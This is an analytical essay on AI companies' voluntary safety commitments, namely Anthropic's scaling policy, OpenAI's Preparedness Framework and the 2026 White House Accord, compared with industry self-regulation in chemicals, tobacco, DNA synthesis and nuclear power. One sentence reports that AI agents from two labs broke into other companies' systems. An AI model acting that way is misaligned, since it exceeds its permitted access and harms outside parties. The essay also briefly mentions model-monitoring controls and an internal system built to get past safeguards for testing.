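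It is unlikely that 11 companies left their weights unguarded. They had promised to protect unreleased weights like "their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", which even a purely selfish company would want to do. Some of the 16 companies hardly develop models, so they had little to guard. More of the zeros probably came from companies not disclosing their security measures than from companies neglecting security, though only an outside security audit could confirm that.

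Apple may also have scored low simply because it had less time to act. It signed about five months before the study's cut-off date, while the first seven companies had 17 months. Earlier signatories tended to score higher, although they may also have been more committed from the start.

The commitments were loosely worded. Where the July 2023 text mentioned particular models, it covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 as part of that frontier. A company could therefore release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without red-teaming it and still keep its commitments. In September the White House changed the comparison for new signatories to each company's own most advanced model. That closed one gap, but other promises, such as a commitment "generally" to empower safety teams, remained almost impossible to break.

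A high score is not much evidence of goodwill either. The White House text describes red-teaming as "essential for building successful products". If so, even an indifferent company would do some of it without promising to. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. They also want each commitment to state its goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it.

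Vague promises that nobody monitored are the best explanation for most of the missing 48%, and indifference is the next most likely. The study created a way to tell the two apart, because a company that had complied quietly could now raise its score by publishing what it already does. Wang and colleagues think most companies could disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security, so if a company still published nothing, indifference would look more likely.

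### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies made a more precise promise, that each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain how the company would look for severe risks and what it would do about them. Anyone could check whether a company had published one by the deadline.

Anthropic already had a framework, published in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (Wildeford, February 2025) reported from the Paris summit that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had just produced theirs, and that Google DeepMind had updated its own. At least eight companies therefore had a framework by the summit. Five of them seem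 to have finished only as the deadline arrived, which suggests that the deadline helped.

Publishing a document takes little effort, however, and an indifferent company can write a framework that never requires it to do anything inconvenient. The promise may still have more force than it appears to. Wildeford explains that when courts decide whether a company was negligent, they often look at what similar companies do. If most developers test for a certain danger, a developer that skips the test could find it harder to defend itself after an accident. But if the companies all weaken their frameworks together, the standard that courts compare them with may fall too.

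According to Anthropic, California, New York and the European Union are among the places that have since started requiring frontier developers to publish a framework. OpenAI has published a separate document showing how its practices meet the Californian and European rules, but it still relies on its voluntary framework for practices that go beyond the law. So the law increasingly requires companies to have a framework, but they can still rewrite much of it.

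In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It later took part in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, and dismissed employees who protested against it. According to Wildeford, Google dropped its 2018 promise in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape.

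Google's stated reason for withdrawing its promise was partly competitive pressure, but the sequence of events is also consistent with indifference to the promise. Google made it under pressure from its staff and withdrew it after showing that it could resist them. Perhaps its leaders sincerely changed their minds about national security. Records of their discussions would help to settle this. Leaders who had changed their minds would have argued about the ethics, rather than talking mostly about the staff while they waited for the opposition to fade.

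### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally defined a series of AI Safety Levels that required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a 2023 statement by Anthropic, says that perhaps the policy's most notable feature is a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company's ability to build stronger models outpaces its ability to follow the safety procedures for them.

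Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) retains the earlier promise, describing it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeats it. Anthropic later wrote that it had made this promise "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

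In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* began to separate what the company will do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive telling Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

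Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

1. The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.
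2. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety, so passing a threshold was unlikely to prompt them to act.
3. The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. RAND, a research organisation, had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

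Anthropic added that it could have kept the old structure by defining the upper levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy. This is a fair argument for admitting the problem openly, but a weaker one for dropping the promise to pause, because the promise was meant for cases where a company cannot build adequate safeguards.

The promise to stop changed as follows:

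| Version | When Anthropic would stop |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for the next level |
| October 2024 and March 2025 | Whenever it lacked safeguards that kept the risk acceptable |
| February 2026 | In certain situations that depend on what competitors do |
| April 2026 | As in February, but it may consider pausing in other cases |
| July 2026 | As in February, but it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases |

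An appendix to the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains two promises to delay, both of which depend on competitors. They concern *highly capable* models, roughly those that could replace the company's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has built such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it promises to delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk, it promises to match or exceed their safety and to delay until it does.

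Anthropic's promise for when it is in the lead puts in writing the plan to get ahead and then slow down. It has the same weakness, because it stops binding Anthropic when a rival gets close. The promise to match careful competitors resembles the best strategy in an assurance game, where each firm paces itself if it expects the others to. But one competitor that is careless, or that is careful but can't prove it, is enough to release Anthropic from this promise. Anthropic concedes that it will often not have the information to tell which situation it is in.

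Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on what it had promised. Anthropic (2023) reserved the right to change the original policy, introducing it as a framework "that will evolve over time". But one commenter under the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus, and that he should hold the company to it. The AI blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless.

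The critics have a good case even if Anthropic complied with the letter of its policy. A promise to pause is useful only when pausing would go against the company's interests. Anthropic withdrew its promise before it faced that choice, writing that the situation it feared, pausing while less careful rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen". Outsiders who had relied on the promise learned that Anthropic would keep it only until the company expected pausing to put it at a disadvantage.

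Competitive pressure explains this change better than bad faith does. Anthropic announced the change, gave its reasons and asked for rules that would bind everyone. It also kept the parts it could feasibly carry out. In May 2025 it switched on the safeguards for the third safety level, including filters that block dangerous questions about biological and chemical weapons, and it says the cost was reasonable. But an indifferent company could have written the same announcement, so it is not strong evidence of Anthropic's motives. Letting an outside body decide whether the conditions in its appendix apply would be better evidence, because a company that wanted an excuse to drop its commitments would have little reason to agree.

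Some smaller changes are harder to blame on competitors, since they don't prevent a company from writing down its safety plans. In 2023, Anthropic promised to write the safety measures for level four before it reached level three. In March 2025 it dropped a similar commitment, to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, because it found that dangerous capabilities did not fall neatly into levels. Two months later it switched on the level-three safeguards as a precaution, and in February 2026 it still described the higher levels as "largely undefined". Most likely, Anthropic promised something it did not yet know how to do, although it may also have given the work too low a priority.

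Anthropic also amended the policy in the same month that it switched on the level-three safeguards, so that the security standard for that level no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but the company narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it. An internal assessment from that spring, showing whether Anthropic could have met the old standard, would help establish whether it made the change for technical reasons or for convenience.

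Something similar seemed to be happening to the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic set it at a model that could compress two years of earlier progress into one. In July it specified that AI tools that merely offset a slowdown from other causes would not meet the threshold. A suspicious reader could have concluded that the company was raising the threshold as its models got closer to it.

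But in November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, in a regulatory filing, the company told investors it had reached this conclusion "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had seen current ones do. The day before, it had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that the model probably did not meet the threshold. A company adjusting its definitions to avoid the threshold would be unlikely to volunteer that it had met it, although the filing was for a stock market listing, where hiding a serious risk can lead to lawsuits.

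On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, Amodei announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic thus did some of what it had promised, which is the best evidence that it did not withdraw the promise out of indifference. The evidence is still limited, because a pause in general release is narrower than a pause in training and Anthropic can end it whenever it likes. Its response when a rival releases a stronger model will show more about its motives than the announcement did.

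The new policy also contains public goals that Anthropic does not treat as binding, and the company has met at least one of them early. That goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal system that could get past Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. Anthropic judged this itself, but the goal was specific enough for an outsider with the right access to check. Meeting it also improved Anthropic's product and did not require the company to slow down, so a company indifferent to safety might have pursued it too.

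### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, so that its safeguards could depend on what competitors did. The company wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

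OpenAI presented the clause as a response to changes in the frontier landscape. Its *Preparedness Framework* also gave a more general reason for the revision. Until then, OpenAI had been able to rely on its models being too weak to cause severe harm, but it expected more capable models to remove that reassurance and require more planning and coordination.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. If a rival had already released a model that helps amateurs build biological weapons, anyone who wanted that help could get it. A second unsafe model would add little danger, and OpenAI could truthfully say that relaxing its own safeguards made hardly any difference. The condition would therefore be easiest to meet when the danger was already greatest. Similarly, each player in Tan's model goes ahead because it expects the disaster whatever it does.

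OpenAI's promise to remain more protective helps, but it only commits the company to being safer than a careless competitor. If a competitor drops its safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own to slightly above that level. A third company with the same clause could then point to OpenAI and do the same. No company in this chain has to be adversarial, and all except the first could truthfully say that they were safer than the worst developer. The public acknowledgement is more valuable, since it would at least warn everyone that the standard had fallen.

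The clause only reserves OpenAI's right to adjust its safeguards, so it does not itself break a commitment. Competitive pressure is the obvious reason for including it, but how OpenAI uses it could reveal more about the company's intentions. A company that was reluctantly following its rivals would restore its safeguards when they improved theirs, while an indifferent one would find reasons not to. OpenAI could make this easier to judge by promising in advance to reverse any adjustment once the rival's system was safe or off the market.

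Under both Anthropic's appendix and OpenAI's clause, how careful the company has to be depends on its least careful competitor. Anthropic's promises add restraint when rivals are careful, while OpenAI's clause removes it when a rival is careless. This is a sensible policy for a company that cannot trust its rivals, but it lets one indifferent developer loosen both companies' promises.

### The White House Accord

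On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk of xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

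The text fills one page, with the signatures on another. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) puts it at under 400 words. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls would monitor what models can do and how they behave, and make sure that they do not hack other systems "in unintended ways".
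2. An internal team would check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator would check the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board would receive the reports and make sure that problems get fixed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, notes that it set no penalties or timeline. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

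The external auditor has to check whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in ANI's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company decides what it intends, so an indifferent company could set weak controls, show the auditor that they work as designed, and pass. None of the four layers requires anyone to publish the results, so the public would be no better informed than it was about the 2023 commitments. An adversarial company could choose an undemanding auditor and control what the auditor sees. Whether a board committee would stop either company depends on how independent boards are.

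The computer scientist Robin Jia told Rugaber and colleagues that, with so much faith in self-policing, it was crucial that the leading labs' intentions be "well-aligned with the broader interest of the American public". Rugaber and colleagues also point out that the companies were already doing some of what they agreed to, or had promised it before. This makes compliance easier, but people can learn less from it.

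A company that cared only about itself had good reasons to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that month in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Signing a page with no penalties is an easy way to respond to such worries, and it may also delay stricter rules. According to Stan, Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated the draft, and Huang helped gather support. None of this shows that the signatories were insincere, since a company that fully intended to comply would also have signed.

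Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch where the others agreed to it. This is weak evidence of indifference, because both companies had made the 2023 commitments, scored at least 60% in Wang and colleagues' study, and published frameworks by the Paris summit. Nvidia did sign, but it was among the companies that scored zero on protecting model weights. If Microsoft and Amazon adopt the four layers anyway, they probably objected to the document or the occasion, but if they adopt none, indifference becomes more plausible.

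The White House Accord now has deadlines, which the White House published on 3 December after its AI task force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

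These dates make the Accord easier to test than the 2023 commitments. Hiring an auditor costs a company of this size very little and gives its rivals no real advantage, so competitive pressure would be a poor excuse for missing the December deadline. Vague wording would also be a poor excuse, because it is easy to tell whether a company has hired an auditor. A missed deadline would therefore point to indifference, unless the company could show that it had tried to hire one and qualified auditors were too scarce.

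Meeting the deadline would reveal much less, since an indifferent company would also do something so easy while the White House was watching. The auditors' contracts will be more informative. A company that wants to know whether its models are safe has reason to let the auditor judge whether its controls are strong enough and publish the conclusion, even if the auditor finds that they aren't.

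## How has self-regulation failed in other industries?

The White House Accord is about ten weeks old, so nobody knows yet how its auditors and board committees will perform. Other industries have policed themselves for decades, long enough for economists and courts to examine the results. In the three cases below, the chemical companies behaved like indifferent actors and the tobacco companies were adversarial, while the companies that make DNA to order seem to be honest, but some of their customers may not be.

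### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans blamed the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox recount in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. A careful company therefore suffered for its competitors' failings, so even a purely selfish company had a reason to want the others to improve.

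The industry's American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded at the end of the 1980s with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed practices without setting targets for results. The pollution code, for example, asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply either by redesigning its factories or by using less paper in its offices.

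Under the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The industry association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but by the time of King and Lenox's study it had never expelled anyone. A member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for this leniency, because it limits how far competitors can punish one another.

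Responsible Care fails the replacement test when a company sets its own target. While a benign company would choose a demanding target, an indifferent one would choose what it already planned to do and then report steady progress towards it.

### Why dirtier companies wanted the badge

Another problem with voluntary clubs is that an industry's worst performers may be the most eager to join, because they have the most use for the club's good name. This is called *adverse selection*, a term from insurance, where the people most eager to buy a policy tend to be those most likely to claim on it.

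Suppose that membership in an industry's self-regulation club is worth 5 to a clean company and 10 to a dirty one, which attracts more lawsuits and protests. Following the rules costs the clean company 2 and the dirty one 12, while joining on paper and ignoring the rules costs either company 1. If somebody enforces the rules, the clean company joins and gains 3, and the dirty one stays out because it would lose 2. If nobody does, the dirty company joins on paper and gains 9. The clean company also gains more by ignoring the rules, 4 instead of 3. This second problem, in which members make less effort once they have the club's protection, is called *moral hazard*.

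Part of that protection is legal, because a standard that most of an industry follows can shield a poor performer in court. King and Lenox note that a chemical company accused of environmental damage could cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.

King and Lenox could test these ideas because American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987. They studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level they would expect for its size and line of business. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members owned roughly a third of the plants.

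Large firms, well-known firms and firms that specialised in chemicals were more likely to be members, as one would expect of companies with a lot to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members also tended to be dirtier than other firms in the same line of business, and to work in dirtier lines of business. This fits adverse selection, although King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

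After joining Responsible Care, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation between firms was 0.8. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, a method that relies on the few firms that joined or left during the study. Their results are therefore weak evidence that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement, and no evidence that it sped up that improvement.

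The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme made campaigners and regulators pay more attention to companies that had not joined. If so, Responsible Care helped reduce pollution, but mostly by exposing non-members to more scrutiny.

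Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more thoroughly with the problem that firms choose whether to join. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates their method with Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey may lead the company to join Responsible Care, which then also covers its plant in Louisiana, but that pressure gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana. Changes at the Louisiana plant are therefore better evidence of the effect of membership than a simple comparison of members with non-members.

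They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. The draft, which covered fewer plants, found no clear effect on average. The conclusion that membership did not reduce pollution is therefore safer than the exact size of the increase.

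Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents, at least at first. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) cites research that found fewer accidents at members' plants than at non-members' plants between 1988 and 2001. The paper's own analysis found no significant benefit between 1995 and 2010, so the improvement may have come early, or other companies may have caught up.

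This difference between accidents and pollution is a good reason to think of the members as indifferent rather than adversarial. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A company that counts only its own losses would work on preventing accidents and neglect pollution.

The American Chemistry Council still presents its Responsible Care programme as a success. In July 2026 it reported, in *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate*, that members were three times as safe as the chemical industry overall. That comparison does not adjust for differences between companies that join and those that don't, so it can't show how much of the gap is due to the programme. It also concerns injuries to employees, which even an indifferent company has reason to prevent.

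### What outside certification changed

In 1996 the association began having industry peers check its members, but these reviews did not look for breaches of regulations. Two years later, campaigners contacted members' plants and found that only 25% were willing and able to share information the programme required them to, according to Li and colleagues.

In 2002 the association agreed to require certification by independent auditors. King and Lenox's study contributed to this decision. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* quotes King as saying that, according to a federal report, their research had "a direct role" in helping the programme achieve its promise. The requirement took effect in 2005. Every member had to complete a first round by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

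Certification made the programme more credible but had no measurable effect on pollution or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

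The most likely explanation is that the auditors checked the wrong thing. They certified management practices, so a company could pass by showing that it had a proper system for setting and reviewing its pollution goals, even if those goals were modest. The auditors required by the White House Accord may have the same problem, since they will check whether a company's controls work as the company intends.

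A kinder explanation is that government regulation had caught up with Responsible Care, which the association recognised by 2002 (Li et al., 2014). Non-members then had to do many of the same things by law, so certification would make less difference. Even if this is right, the law achieved what the programme had promised, and it applied to companies that had never joined.

### The tobacco companies' research committee

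By the end of 1953, American cigarette makers faced evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. On 4 January 1954 they ran an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. They said their responsibility for people's health came before every other consideration in their business. They also promised to fund research into tobacco and health through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

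Tobacco companies supported scientific research, as a responsible industry might have done, but according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, they were following the advice of John W. Hill, who ran a large public relations firm. Hill convinced their chief executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, because they could use it to sow doubt. Their strategy included amplifying sceptics of the link between smoking and disease, partly by funding research.

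The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, looked respectable. Its first scientific director, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, had once run the forerunner of the American Cancer Society, and a board of outside scientists advised on grants. The committee funded real research, although much of it avoided asking whether cigarettes made people ill. Many of the scientists probably meant well, which made the committee more useful to the tobacco companies because the public would not have trusted obvious frauds.

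The tobacco companies' promise of research had no end date, so they could delay action by calling the question of whether smoking was harmful open and asking smokers and governments to wait for the answer. In 1972, eight years after the US Surgeon General publicly concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, described this approach in an internal memo. He called it a "holding strategy" that consisted partly of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

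The tobacco industry shows the limits of asking a company what evidence would make it change course. In 1954 a vice-president of Philip Morris said publicly that the company would stop business the next day if it knew its product harmed customers. An adversarial company can safely make such a promise if it also decides when the evidence is good enough, so the question is useful only if the company names someone else to judge the evidence.

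The tobacco industry used voluntary rules in a similar way in Britain. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 strategic planning document, written for a major UK-based tobacco company, which showed that tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements on matters such as marketing were ineffective. They promoted the agreements anyway to keep out binding rules and to gain credibility with governments and access to them, then quietly got around the agreements. Unlike the chemical industry, whose codes were weak partly because its members did not want to be bound, the tobacco companies valued weak agreements as a way to avoid stronger ones.

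In 1999 the US government sued the tobacco companies under a racketeering law written to fight organised crime. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* summarises the charge as coordinated conduct by the companies. They answered that their promises in the Frank Statement were not false when made, and that they had kept them through decades of funding. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them in a 1,742-page opinion. According to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*, she found "overwhelming evidence" that the industry had broken racketeering law. An appeals court upheld most of her order in 2009, as Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA* records. The court affirmed the liability of every defendant except the research council and the Tobacco Institute, which no longer operated.

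The companies' first defence is interesting even though they lost. If some executives did mean what they said in January 1954, before they knew how strong the evidence would become, they would have turned adversarial later, as honesty became more damaging to their business. Anyone who investigated their motives at the start could have correctly judged them sincere, but that judgement would have been wrong for the next forty years.

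Outsiders had little chance of noticing the change. They could see the grants, the scientists and the public promises, but the documents that revealed the strategy came out only through whistleblowers and lawsuits. Researchers published the first study of those documents in 1995. The council lasted 44 years. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* notes that a legal settlement ordered its dissolution in 1998, and that Kessler's ruling later barred the companies from recreating it in another form.

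### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely buy DNA from companies that build it to order. A customer sends a genetic sequence online and receives the molecule by post. Most customers are doing ordinary research, but somebody could try to order part of a dangerous virus.

Many gene synthesis providers screen their orders. Software compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and a specialist reviews any close match. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order. If it isn't satisfied, it can refuse the order and alert the authorities. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which several providers founded in 2009, sets common screening rules for its members. The consortium estimates that its members account for about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity.

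Screening costs money, brings in no customers and occasionally turns one away. Companies that screen when no law requires it are behaving much as benign actors would, though a selfish company might also want to avoid being the one that supplied a bioterrorist. Their response to a weakness in screening software was also encouraging. Microsoft researchers found the weakness in 2023 and worked with the software's developers and with providers to distribute a fix before publishing the finding in *Science* in 2025.

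In a test published in 2024, researchers in Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. Of the 38 providers they tried, 36 shipped the fragments, which the researchers did not use to make a virus.

The fragments were legal to sell, and the buyers really were biosecurity researchers. Because screening covers customers as well as sequences, a provider that ships to a legitimate laboratory has not necessarily made a mistake, and the test doesn't show that 36 companies would have supplied a terrorist. But providers check customers most closely when the software has flagged a sequence. If the software misses a dangerous sequence, a specialist may never see the order, which leaves the customer check as the only safeguard.

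The arithmetic that made ten well-meaning actors dangerous in the unilateralist's curse also applies to these companies. Even if each of 38 providers independently caught 90% of dangerous orders, the chance that all 38 would catch a given order would be 0.9³⁸, or about 2%, so a persistent buyer would almost certainly find one that shipped it. The buyer's chances would be lower if providers used similar software and missed the same orders. The consortium's 80% share also gives limited protection, because a malicious buyer can order from the other 20%.

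Sharing warnings would help a great deal. If the first provider to catch an order immediately warned the rest, and they all refused that customer, the buyer would fail at the first attempt nine times out of ten. Honest competitors can set up such a system much more easily than suspicious ones. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for providers to share data on potentially malicious customers.

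U.S. federal guidance had asked companies to screen since 2010, but it was voluntary. In April 2024 the Biden administration adopted a framework that would have required researchers with federal funding to buy only from providers that screened. This would have put commercial pressure on providers, but it would not have directly bound companies that sold only to other customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026 no federal law required providers to screen their orders, although members of Congress had introduced bills to require it. Some providers support a legal requirement because it would also bind competitors that save money by not screening.

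### Where better members would have helped

The replacement test also works in reverse, with benign companies in place of the real ones. Benign chemical companies would have set themselves demanding targets, and Responsible Care would probably have worked as written. Its failure shows that self-regulation can fail without anyone plotting against it. Weak rules attracted companies that wanted the badge of membership, and auditors later enforced those rules with no measurable effect on pollution.

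Well-intentioned tobacco companies would have published what they knew, but the real ones created the research committee for the opposite purpose. Unlike the other two schemes, it did more harm the better it appeared to work, because more money, more distinguished scientists and more members would all have made the case for delay more convincing.

Replacing the DNA companies would change much less, because most of them already seem to want the safe outcome. Their screening can fail even if every member of the consortium is honest, because the threat comes from customers, who aren't party to its agreement. An agreement among AI companies would have the same weakness if it ensured that every developer acted in good faith but did nothing about people who might steal or misuse their models.

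## Why has self-regulation sometimes held?

Responsible Care let each chemical company evaluate itself. American nuclear utilities had faced much the same problem of a shared bad reputation a few years earlier, and they chose to have staff from other utilities evaluate them.

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", in addition to obeying strict government rules. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation that inspects nuclear plants. Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs.

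The motive was largely selfish, because another accident anywhere could have ended the whole industry. One utility chairman told Claims Journal (2010), "The industry knows we sink or swim together." Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Officials told him that before the accident, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling drew on Rees's account when it studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

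When one company's accident would hurt the whole industry, companies have a reason to want safety rules but little reason to obey them. Suppose an accident at any of 26 utilities would cost each of them 1,000. A safety programme costs a utility 5 a year and lowers its own yearly chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. That saves the utility only 1 a year, so a utility indifferent to the others' losses won't pay for it. If all 26 adopt the programme, each spends 5 a year and saves about 26. They would all vote for it, but each could then gain 4 a year by quietly skipping it. INPO needed a way to make skipping the programme cost a utility more than 4 a year.

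### Inspections, grades and premiums

An INPO inspection team has about 20 members. Roughly a third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. When the oil spill commission studied INPO, its teams visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. They spent two weeks on data the plant had sent in advance, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up and reviewing their findings. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want plants to aim for ticking boxes. Many of its inspectors run reactors and know what a good control room looks like.

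INPO grades each site from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40% of sites get a 1, and only 10 to 15% get a 3 or a 4. At a conference each year, INPO's president reads out every site's grade to the utilities' chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it to the others on the spot. At the larger dinner, INPO names only the plants that got a 1, an honour that one former nuclear executive compared to an Academy Award.

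The public never sees the grades. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid, and it lets executives offer to lend staff to a struggling plant without publicizing its problems. INPO circulates the lessons from each inspection with the plant's name removed. If it finds serious problems at a plant, it tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

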